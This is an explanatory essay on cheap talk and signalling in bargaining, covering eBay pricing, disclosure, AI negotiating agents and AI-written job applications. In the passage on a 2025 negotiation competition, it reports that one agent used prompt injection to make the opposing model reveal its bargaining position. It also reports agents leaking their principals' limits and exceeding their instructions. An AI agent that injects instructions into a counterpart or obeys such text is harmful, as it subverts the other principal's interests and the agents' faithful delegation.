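Talk looks less likely to help in haggling over a price, because every buyer wants the seller to think his limit is low. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, give an example in which a good is worth $100 to the buyer with probability 5%, $50 with probability 30%, and $10 otherwise. The good costs the seller $40 with probability 40% and nothing otherwise. Without talk, she asks $50 whatever her cost, and she and the buyer together gain $14.40 on average.

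The buyer could propose a code in which he says "A" if his value is 100 or 10, and "B" if it is 50. The seller's best price after "B" is 50. Her best price after "A" is 100 if her cost is 40, and 10 if her cost is zero. If the buyer kept to the code, the average total gain would rise to 18.30, and both sides would be better off. But a buyer with a value of 50 gains nothing by saying "B", and gains 24 on average by saying "A". The seller can work this out, so she ignores the message.

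Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that no other code would do better. When one seller offers one good and sets the price after any number of rounds of talk, each side's expected gain is the same as in an equilibrium without informative talk. Their theorem assumes that the two sides have private, independent values and deal only once.

It also assumes that the seller names the price. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, considered talk before negotiations in which both sides can influence the price. A keen buyer has a lot to gain, so he mainly worries about losing the deal. A less keen buyer loses little if the talks collapse, so he will risk that for a better price. If claiming not to be keen makes the other side more likely to walk away, the claim may be worth making only for buyers who aren't keen.

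In the van sale, suppose a quarter of sellers are eager and would accept 4,000 dollars, while the rest are reluctant and want at least 8,000. Before they meet, the buyer, who values the van at either 10,000 or 6,000 dollars, tells the seller whether he is keen. To keep the seller's side simple, suppose the buyer learns her limit at the meeting and they split the surplus she expects, given what he has said.

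| Buyer's statement | Eager seller (25%) | Reluctant seller (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm keen" | Price 7,000 | Price 9,000 |
| "I'm not keen" | Price 5,000 | No meeting |

A high-value buyer who admits to being keen gains either 3,000 or 1,000, for an average of 1,500. If he denies it, he gains 5,000 a quarter of the time, for an average of 1,250, so he tells the truth. A low-value buyer can't afford either price in the first row, so he says he isn't keen and gains 250 on average. The buyer's answer therefore reveals his type, even though neither answer has a direct cost. If half the sellers were eager, however, a high-value buyer would average 2,000 by telling the truth and 2,500 by lying. He has no reason to lie only if eager sellers make up no more than a third of all sellers.

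Talk can help even a seller who sets the price if there is something besides the price to discuss. In another of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, a dealer has one car, which cost 30 and is red or blue. Half the buyers are enthusiasts, who would pay 48 for their favourite colour and 46 for the other. The rest would pay 40 for their favourite and nothing for the other. If the buyer says nothing, the dealer reveals the colour and asks 46. If the buyer names his favourite before he learns the colour, the dealer asks 40 when it matches, to be sure of a sale, and 46 when it doesn't. Her average profit rises from 8 to 9, and the buyer's average gain from 0.5 to 2. An enthusiast gains 4 on average whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has no reason to lie.

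Speaking can leave the speaker worse off. In a third example, a seller with two goods asks the buyer which he values more, then sets her prices. Asking raises her average profit from 335 to 339 and lowers his average gain from 15 to 11. He can't protect himself by keeping quiet, because she can say in advance which answer she will take silence to mean.

### Round prices on eBay

Sellers can also reveal that they are keen to sell, and many on eBay seem to do so by choosing a round price. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2015) examined 10.5 million listings of collectibles from June 2012 to May 2013, all priced between 50 and 550 dollars and open to offers. About 2.8 million received an offer and 2.1 million sold. Just over 5% were listed at an exact multiple of 100 dollars.

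Backus and colleagues (2019) compared these round listings with others at nearby prices, such as $98 or $103. They report that round listings received offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell.

| Outcome | Round listings compared with nearby prices | Average for all listings |
|---|---|---|
| First offer, at a listing price of 100 dollars | 4 to 5 dollars lower | – |
| First offer, at a listing price of 500 dollars | 29 to 39 dollars lower | – |
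| Wait for the first offer | 6 to 12 days shorter | 28 days |
| Wait for a sale | 10 to 16 days shorter | 39 days |
| Chance of a sale within 60 days | 3 to 6 percentage points higher | 20% |

A round price costs nothing in itself, since anyone who lists an item at 100 dollars could have listed it at 103. What keeps the signal informative is that sellers differ in how much they mind not selling. Near 100 dollars, items with precise prices sold for about 82 dollars on average and those with round prices for about 77. Take the chance of a sale to be 20% for the first group and 25% for the second, and suppose an unsold item is worth c to its owner. The two choices are equally good when

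0.20 × (82 − c) = 0.25 × (77 − c),

which gives a c of 57 dollars. On this rough calculation, sellers who value the item at less than that should choose the round price and the others a precise one. Sellers in a hurry have a further reason to choose the round price.

Backus and colleagues argue that this is a separating equilibrium only if sellers who choose different prices really differ and buyers know it. They found evidence of both. When offered the same fraction of the listing price, sellers with round prices were more likely to accept than other sellers, and those who countered asked for less. Buyers also opened round listings more often, by about 0.7 views a day at 100 dollars, when the average listing got about two views a day. The search results they chose from showed little more than a title, a picture and a price.

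The comparison might be misleading if round-price items were worse in some way that buyers could see and the researchers couldn't. To test this, the researchers used British listings that also appeared on the American site, where the search results converted the price into dollars. A price of £100 looked round to British buyers but not to Americans, though both saw the same photographs. Across 2.3 million offers, a round price in pounds lowered British offers relative to American ones, by about £2 for items listed at £100 and £15 to £19 for items listed at £500. The Americans could see the original price once they opened the listing, so the true effect is probably larger.

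Experienced sellers also use round prices, though less often than novices, and get even lower offers when they do. This counts against another possible explanation, that round prices reveal careless sellers whom buyers then exploit. A price of 99.99 has much the same effect as 100, which suggests that buyers are responding to a convention rather than to the number itself. The evidence is weakest on whether each seller makes the best choice for themselves, because the data don't show what an unsold item is worth to its owner. The researchers tried to calculate how impatient a seller would have to be to find the two prices equally good, but the answer could be almost anything, depending on their assumptions.

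They found a similar but much smaller pattern in house sales in Illinois. Among homes listed by the same agent, those with asking prices at multiples of 50,000 dollars sold for 0.15% less, or about 600 dollars. The data left out homes that didn't sell, so the study couldn't test whether round prices also made a sale more likely.

Written messages seem to help too. On 23 May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users attach a message to an offer, but mobile app users still couldn't. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) compares the two groups over eight weeks and 3.3 million negotiations. It estimates that messages made the people who used them eight percentage points more likely to reach a deal, which cut failures by 14%. The effect grew over the first four weeks, as regular sellers' messages became more alike. According to Backus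 and Tadelis, experienced sellers were polite but not effusive and mentioned fees that buyers might not expect. Some of the benefit may therefore come from clearing up practical matters rather than from changing what either side believes about the other's limit.

### Documents that can be withheld but not forged

With hard evidence, the sender can keep quiet but can't lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) independently showed that the sender can then end up revealing everything they know, even what they would prefer to hide.

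Suppose vans are equally likely to be worth 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 or 10,000 dollars to buyers. Each owner has an inspection report that proves the van's value and can show it for free. Buyers compete, so they pay what they expect a van to be worth. If nobody shows a report, every van sells for the average, 7,000 dollars. The owner of a 10,000-dollar van can get more by showing the report. Once the owners of the best vans do this, buyers expect less from vans whose owners don't show a report.

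| Vans sold without a report | Price without a report | Owner who gains most by showing one |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 | 7,000 | The owner of the 10,000 van |
| 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 | 6,000 | The owner of the 8,000 van |
| 4,000 and 6,000 | 5,000 | The owner of the 6,000 van |
| 4,000 only | 4,000 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. It can happen all at once, because buyers who follow the reasoning will immediately offer 4,000 for any van without a report. The owner of the worst van gains nothing by hiding its report, and every other owner shows theirs.

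Documents can also overcome Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit, which depends on the parties being free to misreport their values. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser cite work by Mao, Paes Leme and Wang in which both sides can disclose verifiable information, and the best way of exchanging it makes trade fully efficient.

Unravelling stops early if buyers doubt that the report exists. Suppose half of all owners, whatever their van is worth, never had an inspection. An owner who shows no report may then have nothing to hide. In equilibrium, buyers pay 6,333 dollars for a van without a report, so an owner who can prove that a van is worth 6,000 does better to say nothing. That price is the average value of the vans sold without a report. Two-thirds of these vans were never inspected and are worth 7,000 on average, while the other third belong to owners who are hiding bad news and are worth 5,000 on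 average. Owners of the two better vans still show their reports if they have them. Owners of good vans that were never inspected lose out, because buyers can't tell them from owners who are hiding something.

A cost of disclosure has a similar effect. If a report that buyers will accept costs 2,500 dollars, the owner of a 6,000-dollar van would keep 3,500 after showing one. Even the worst van sells for 4,000, so this owner stays silent. In one equilibrium, the two worst vans both sell for 5,000, while the owner of the 8,000-dollar van pays for a report and keeps 5,500. In another, the owner of the 8,000-dollar van stays silent too. Documents that software can check may lower such costs.

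The argument also assumes that buyers become suspicious when there is no report. Suppose three quarters of them treat a missing report as no news and pay 7,000 dollars. The rest work out which vans are likely to be sold without a report and pay 5,000, the average value of those vans. An owner who shows no report then gets 6,500 on average, so the owner of a van worth 6,000 hides the report. The trusting buyers overpay by 2,000 on average.

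### People who would rather not lie

Many people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them, as Valley and colleagues' bargaining experiments suggested, although the basic model of cheap talk assumes otherwise. In experiments modelled on Sobel and Crawford's game, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found in 2006 that senders consistently revealed more information than any equilibrium allows. Backus and colleagues note that this fits the aversion to lying that Uri Gneezy reported in 2005. It also fits an explanation that requires no dislike of lying, in which some people start by telling the truth and others reason from there.

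Navin Kartik adds a cost of lying to the theory in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. His *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts this cost with openly wasting money. Burning 500 dollars costs every type the same, whereas saying "I can't go above 6,000" costs something only to a buyer who could. The statement therefore costs less for the type it truthfully describes, as the single-crossing condition requires. If being believed would save a high-value buyer 2,000 dollars, the statement is fully credible when he would give up at least that much to avoid telling the lie.

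Few people dislike lying that much, but a seller can learn something even if only some buyers are honest. Suppose an eager seller thinks the buyer is equally likely to value the van at 10,000 or 6,000. As before, she asks 10,000 unless the chance of a high value is below one third. Now suppose that 60% of high-value buyers won't lie about their limit. Out of 1,000 buyers, all 500 with a low value say they can't go above 6,000, and so do the 200 high-value buyers who are willing to lie. Only 200 of the 700 buyers who say this, or 29%, have a high value, so she asks them for 6,000 and sells to low-value buyers she would otherwise have lost. The 200 liars get the same price because the other 300 high-value buyers are honest. If half or fewer of the high-value buyers were honest, the statement would no longer lower the price. A seller who hears it from an AI agent therefore needs to know whether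 the agent is also reluctant to lie.

Talk can also hurt negotiations. Backus and colleagues mention an experiment by Eyal Ert and co-authors, published in 2014, on a situation similar to bargaining over goods of doubtful quality. Letting the parties communicate made them more suspicious, and more negotiations failed.

| Kind of message | What makes it believable | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rough statement about capacity or needs | The speaker would also suffer from a large mistake | The speaker's bias is too great, or the listener ignores all talk |
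| Admission of being keen, such as a round price | It gets a worse price but a better chance of a deal | A denial hardly reduces the chance of a deal, or the other side takes the whole surplus |
| Document that can't be forged | Those with good news show it, so silence suggests bad news | The document may not exist, costs too much to show, or isn't missed by the buyer |
| Plain statement by someone who dislikes lying | A lie is uncomfortable for the liar | The stakes outweigh the discomfort, or too few speakers feel any |

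## Adding AI agents to the model

When the van buyer haggles for himself, the seller infers his type directly from what he says. An AI agent adds a step. The buyer's type affects the instructions he writes, and the instructions and the language model together produce the messages and offers. To estimate the buyer's limit, the seller has to infer the instructions from the messages and offers, then the type from the instructions, and she can get either inference wrong.

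Write m for the instructions, β(m | b) for the probability that a principal of type b writes them, and π(x | m) for the probability that the model sends message x when it has those instructions. After seeing x, the seller's belief is

μ(b | x) = p(b) · Σ β(m | b) · π(x | m) / Σ p(b′) · β(m | b′) · π(x | m),

where the upper sum runs over all possible instructions and the lower one over all instructions and types. This is Bayes' rule as before, except that the chance of a move is now an average over the instructions that might lie behind it. The model doesn't need to be a player with aims of its own. Its behaviour π can be part of the rules of the game, like the lottery that draws the types. In equilibrium, each type of principal then writes the best instructions it can, given what the model will do with them.

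### Who can see what

| | Principal's type | Instructions | Model's habits | Messages and offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Knows it | Wrote them | Knows them only from experience | Can usually read them, often too late |
| Agent | Knows what the principal has told it | Has them in full | Can't reliably describe them | Has them all |
| Other side | Has to infer it | Has to infer them | May not even know which model it is | Has them all |

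*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns this arrangement into a test for negotiating agents. The agent's instructions contain the principal's limit and a more favourable figure at which it may accept without asking. They also include facts about the principal, some of them sensitive. The agent can't see the other side's limit or tactics.

Real cases can involve more hidden information than this. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that developers, platforms or advertisers can be "shadow principals" whose aims also shape what an agent does. The buyer may be as unaware of them as the seller. Negotiators may also be unsure whether a person or a program wrote the other side's last offer. In an experiment reported in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), players decided privately on each turn whether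 to act for themselves or hand the turn to an AI.

### Secret instructions don't commit anyone

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can gain by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, provided the other side can see them. Suppose both sides in the van sale know that the buyer's limit is 10,000 dollars and the seller's is 4,000, so they would split the surplus at a price of 7,000. If the buyer instead sends an agent that can't pay more than 5,000, and shows the seller the instructions, only 1,000 dollars of surplus is left to split and the price falls to 4,500.

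Instructions that the seller can't see don't affect the price she asks. If that price is 7,000, a secret cap of 5,000 only loses the buyer a deal worth 3,000 to him.

However, the seller might expect a cap of 5,000. If she names one final price, she then asks 5,000, and the buyer has no reason to raise the cap. This is the empty threat from the first van example, but here perfect Bayesian equilibrium doesn't remove it, because an agent that can't change its instructions would refuse a price of 5,500 that the buyer would accept. The outcome is still fragile, because if there is even a small chance that the seller will ask 5,500, the buyer does better with a higher cap. Michael Katz analysed hidden contracts of this kind in 1991 and showed that, in the simplest case, they lead only to outcomes that were already Nash equilibria without an agent.

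When an agent says that its principal won't let it go above 5,000, the statement is cheap talk unless the agent can prove its instructions. The agent also has to follow those instructions, and early agents did not do so reliably. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a test in which a buyer hoped to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone, but the agent agreed to pay 900.

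Showing the other side a cap helps only if the cap is below the real limit. Liu measured how much an agent loses by revealing the limit itself. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the surplus available to it on average, but none when Liu added one sentence stating the principal's limit and changed nothing else. The agent lost the whole surplus because Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the stated limit and stay there, and a less aggressive opponent would take less.

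### Reading the model along with the principal

In the earlier stalling example, a quick reply raised the seller's estimate of the probability that the buyer had a high value from 30% to 63%, so she asked for 10,000 dollars instead of 6,000. Suppose the buyers now use AI agents, and 20% of high-value buyers and 80% of low-value buyers tell their agents to "hold out", while the rest tell them to "close quickly". Because the model tends to be helpful, it answers at once 90% of the time when told to close quickly and 80% of the time when told to hold out.

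Out of 1,000 buyers, 300 have a high value. Their agents send 264 prompt replies, of which 216 come from the 240 agents told to close quickly and 48 from the 60 told to hold out. The agents of the 700 low-value buyers send 574. High-value buyers therefore account for 264 of the 838 prompt replies, or 32%. This is just below the one-third share at which the seller would raise her price, and she should ask 6,000 however fast the reply comes. If she interprets an agent's prompt reply as she would a person's, she asks 10,000 and loses more than two thirds of the buyers whose agents replied promptly.

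If the seller knows which model the agent uses, she can correct for its habits by running it herself with different instructions and counting how often it stalls. Some habits are common enough across models to recognise. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian programs in the same trading games. The Bayesian programs made aggressive proposals that the other players often refused, while the language models favoured conservative ones. A cautious opening offer from an agent may therefore reflect the general habits of language models more than anything about the principal.

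Principals who use the same model may look alike to the seller. In the extreme case, the model's output doesn't depend on its instructions, so π(x | m) is the same for every m and the seller's belief stays at 30% whatever she reads. The types then pool even though no principal chose to. Shorter instructions make principals harder to tell apart because they leave more to the model's defaults. However, if buyers with more at stake are more likely to pay for a better model, the choice of model is itself a signal.

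### When nine refusals take three minutes

In the earlier waiting example, a van buyer needed nine rounds of delay to prove a low limit. Between people, a round might take a day. Zhu and colleagues' agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, took about 10.5 seconds per response, so two such agents could exchange nine offers and replies in just over three minutes. If a gain of 5,000 dollars shrinks by 10% a day, the example's rate per round, those three minutes cost the buyer about a dollar, so the seller learns nothing about his limit from nine refusals.

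The buyer would still have to wait nearly nine days to prove that his limit is low. The agents could exchange about 35,000 rounds in that time, but only the calendar delay counts as proof. An agent can create a delay by pausing to consult its principal, but the seller can't tell whether it is really waiting for an answer.

Fast rounds also hurt a seller who can't commit to a price. When rounds were slow, the van seller could ask 6,400 dollars at first. With rounds of about 20 seconds and the same discount of 10% a day, she can ask only about ten cents above 6,000. If she could show that her agent wasn't allowed to cut the price, she could ask 10,000 and gain 3,000 on average instead of 2,000, so visible instructions become more valuable as rounds get shorter. Telling a language model to be patient or impatient changes how it splits a surplus, so instructions about patience can still matter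 even when delay barely reduces the value of a deal.

### Project Deal

The fullest public account of agents bargaining for real people over real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's Slack channels without consulting anyone.

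Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know which version was real until they had answered a survey. The real version was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. The employees then met to swap the goods.

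| Comparison | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku, deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller, price of the same item | 2.68 dollars higher | 0.030 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer, price of the same item | 2.45 dollars lower | 0.015 |
| Seller asked for aggressive bargaining, chance that an item sells | 5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
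| Buyer asked for aggressive bargaining, price paid | 0.56 dollars higher | 0.778 |

The median price was only 12 dollars, so the choice of AI model made a difference of about a fifth in price. The gap could be much wider on a single item. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for 65 dollars, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for 38.

The people with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. In theory, a principal who gets poor results changes the instructions or the agent, but these participants had no reason to think anything was wrong.

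Aggressive instructions had no significant effect. Sellers who wanted tough bargaining got about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, and most of the difference disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for those prices. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random while participants chose their own bargaining style. With 69 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The setting was also gentle, since the participants were colleagues and one of them told Claude he didn't want to seem like a haggler.

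One transcript shows how readily an agent can give away its principal's position. An employee had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. In one of the all-Opus markets, it began its search for a bike by announcing that it had "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket", which was the employee's whole budget. The seller's agent could have asked for all of it, but asked $75 for the folding bike and settled for $65. Liu's scripted opponent would have taken the full $100. *Loyal Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small model trained to protect its principal. The model leaked information mostly when bargaining, and did so by over-explaining a legitimate point rather than by giving in to persuasion.

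### How much of the principal gets through

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how much of what a principal wants is lost before it reaches the agent's instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and ranked ten books. Their agents' rankings agreed with their own on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what the agents didn't know about their principals rather than to how they traded. It also reran the markets dozens of times and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

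*Agentic Interactions*, by the economists Imas, Lee and Misra, reports evidence to the contrary. Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for both the buyer's and the seller's agent in the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents won. If agents behave alike when their principals share a goal, the results should have varied only because of the model's randomness.

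Outcomes varied a lot. The principals' measured personal characteristics, including demographics and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents never had access to them. Numerical summaries of the wording of the instructions explained 63%. *Agentic Interactions* reports in its abstract that outcomes were, if anything, more widely spread than when people negotiated with each other. According to notes on a talk by Imas that Bronevetsky (2026) posted under the same title, people mostly split the surplus equally, and the gender gap among people reversed among agents. So a shared model doesn't necessarily make principals look alike, at least when they put effort into their instructions.

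Imas and colleagues call the ability to write instructions that serve one's own goal "machine fluency". It makes an agent's offers harder to interpret. All the buyers in the study had the same limit, so a tough offer reflected the person who wrote the instructions, not what the car was worth to them. A seller who inferred a low limit from a tough offer would have been wrong.

Imas and colleagues also found that better models made little difference, which seems to contradict Anthropic's results. Anthropic mentions the tension but doesn't resolve it. Differences in design could explain it. The Camry participants wrote and tested detailed strategies for one simple negotiation over price, which left the model little to add. In Project Deal, the agents worked from a short interview and had to find partners, choose among hundreds of items and set prices. Anthropic also compared its strongest model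 with its smallest. The model probably matters more, relative to the instructions, when principals leave the strategy to the agent.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment, a competition held in February 2025. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents held 180,098 negotiations over the price of a table or chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness). Many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where most of the researchers work.

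Warm agents earned more points overall than cold agents because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points per deal. Dominant agents got a larger share of the value in the deals they closed, but they talked for longer, and long conversations tended to end without agreement. A tough bargainer faces the same trade-off in Abreu and Gul's model. The link between warmth and points is a correlation, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

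An agent's warmth also reveals nothing about its principal's limit if any principal can tell an agent to be warm. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes setting an agent's warmth and dominance to chosen levels, such as 50 out of 100, for research. A principal of any type can do much the same with a one-sentence instruction.

One of the agents that claimed the most value avoided the inference problem by using prompt injection. Its messages included text that the other model treated as an instruction, and the other agent responded by revealing its bargaining position. Agents that faced the injecting agent rated it among the worst 12% to deal with, and because the competition also counted those ratings, it didn't win. But the technique undermines the delegated game's assumption that instructions stay private unless the principal or agent chooses to share them. The agent that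 earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations was instructed to plan at length before bargaining and to keep its reasoning hidden.

### Where agents negotiate at the end of 2026

Companies use such agents mainly with suppliers. In June 2026 MIT Sloan named Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as firms whose agents already handle supplier deals at scale. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart's platform negotiates with more suppliers than its staff could deal with individually. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that this scale multiplies systematic errors as well as gains. A supplier who deals with the same agent every quarter can also learn which of the agent's refusals are final.

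Consumer agents are at an earlier stage. Liu says personal agents are beginning to negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and private sales. People may be slow to let agents negotiate for them. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips with private values. They gained most on average when they could hand their turns to an agent, but they preferred an agent that only gave advice. About half of the benefit went to players who hadn't used the agent, because they received better offers from those who had. However, the overall group gain lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

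In October 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how an agent should press its principal's case while treating the other side fairly (Colliander, *AI ska förhandla din lön*, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment (凤凰网, *未来买东西不用自己砍价？*, 2026). The company was reportedly weighing how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. It had also reportedly explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. If the agent could show that document to the other side, and the user couldn't secretly replace it, the document would serve as the kind of commitment Schelling described.

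## Checking whether AI has made a signal too cheap

A costly signal stays credible only while the wrong type would lose by copying it. AI tools now produce many things that used to take skill or effort, such as a detailed proposal or a well-judged letter, so anyone who relies on such a signal has to work out again whether the wrong type would still lose by using AI to copy it.

In Spence's example, the signal raises an applicant's pay from 1 to 2. Each unit of it costs an unproductive applicant 1 and a productive one 0.5, so requiring one unit separates them. Now suppose the signal is written work instead of education, and AI cuts the unproductive applicant's cost to 0.55 per unit but doesn't help the productive one, who already writes well. The unproductive applicant will now produce one unit, because it costs him 0.55 and raises his pay by 1. To deter him, the employer must require 1/0.55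 units, or about 1.82, which costs the productive applicant 0.91.

| Effect of AI | Unproductive applicant's unit cost | Productive applicant's unit cost | Least signal that separates them | Productive applicant's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Helps the unproductive a little | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Helps the unproductive a lot | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| Makes the costs equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | None | – |
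| Halves both costs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Saves each of them 0.4 a unit | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.17 |

Cheaper production therefore makes honest signalling more expensive before it stops the signal from working. In the third row, the productive applicant pays almost twice as much to be recognised as productive, even though nobody's unit cost has risen. When both applicants have the same unit cost, any amount of signalling that deters the unproductive applicant also uses up the productive applicant's whole pay rise, so the signal can't tell them apart.

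The productive applicant's total signalling cost depends on the ratio of the two applicants' costs per unit of signal, so halving both leaves it unchanged. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) draws the same distinction: a signal stops working if AI gives both types the same cost, but keeps some of its power if AI halves both costs. After halving, though, applicants need twice as much of the signal, and there is a limit to how much a letter can be tailored. The last row shows that AI can also lower the total cost of honest signalling, if it cuts the productive applicant's cost per unit by a larger share than the other applicant's.

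A signal can stop being worthwhile well before the costs are equal. In the third row, the productive applicant keeps 1.09 after paying for the signal. If nobody signalled, the employer would pay everyone the average, which is more than 1.09 if over 9% of applicants are productive. Before AI, over half had to be productive for the average to exceed what a productive applicant kept after signalling.

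AI can even hurt the people who use it. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a professor who can write a student a strong recommendation letter, where AI cuts the effort required from 4 units to 1. The professor ends up worse off because the employer knows that strong letters have become easy to write and takes them seriously only one time in six. The professor can't avoid this by credibly promising not to use AI.

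### What happened to job applications

The best-measured case is the written job application. On Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs, each interested worker sends a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job and the application. That time averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They measured the signal by having Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they fitted the job.

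Before ChatGPT, proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Workers who spent longer than usual on a proposal got a higher score, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Raising the score by one standard deviation helped a worker's chances with employers as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth 14.85 dollars. This understates the fall, because scores had become more spread out and each point counted for only about a third as much as before. Among hired workers, the score no longer predicted a five-star rating. The time they had spent on the proposal still did, but employers can't see that. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among those written with the tool, the proposals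 that took longest tended to score lowest.

The middle stage of the table, in which honest signalling takes more effort, doesn't show up in these data. Workers spent less time on each application than before, about 65 seconds. The market seems to have gone almost straight to the stage where the signal fails, perhaps because a tool that writes a proposal in one click reduces everyone's effort to almost nothing.

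To work out who loses, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker has a hidden ability and a hidden cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Employers see the price, the proposal and the worker's record, and hire whoever seems the best value. Galdin and Silbert inferred abilities and costs from the choices workers made, given their chances of getting the job. They estimate that employers would pay 52 dollars for one standard deviation more ability, and that the correlation between proposals and ability was 0.55. The characteristics employers could see directly, including reputation on the website, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

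They then simulated the same market with proposals that carry no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they do badly when employers choose mainly on price. Wages fell by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%, while employers gained very slightly because lower wages more than offset the weaker hires. The simulation is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

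Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of Freelancer.com's AI tool. The website introduced it without warning on 19 April 2023 for workers on its more expensive membership plans, and employers couldn't see who used it. The data cover more than 5 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs, from three months before the launch to five months after. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how much a letter's wording overlapped with the job post's. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it most helped workers who had previously written generic letters.

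After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting the job disappeared. Employers reacted within a month. Those who had hired recently cut the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, and the others by 29%. Employers discounted letters written with the tool by 70%, but they also discounted letters written without it by 36%. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, but a worker who wrote every word would have received the same discount.

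Employers gave 22% more weight to workers' reputations when deciding whom to contact. The shares of jobs filled and completed didn't change, and neither did wages, although wages fall in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. Work histories may have replaced the lost information, or five months may have been too short for wages to adjust. If reputation reveals as little about ability as Galdin and Silbert estimate, employers have recovered only a small part of the information they lost, and newcomers without a work history are worse off.

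Effort may still improve a worker's chances. Workers submitted more than three quarters of the AI drafts within a minute. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on editing, the chance of getting the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues caution that the editing may not be the cause. Workers may, for instance, put more effort into applications for jobs that suit them.

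### Whom the help helps

AI doesn't have to make a signal less informative. In the model of Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the quality of a pitch is the sum of effort, expertise, luck and a boost from AI that differs from person to person. The reader knows that AI is available but not how much it helped a particular sender. Let V be the variance of expertise, N that of luck and B that of the boost, and let C be the covariance of expertise and boost, which is positive if AI helps experts more. Without AI, a pitch accounts for a share V/(V + N) of the variation in expertise. With AI, the share is

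(V + C)² / [V · (V + B + 2C + N)].

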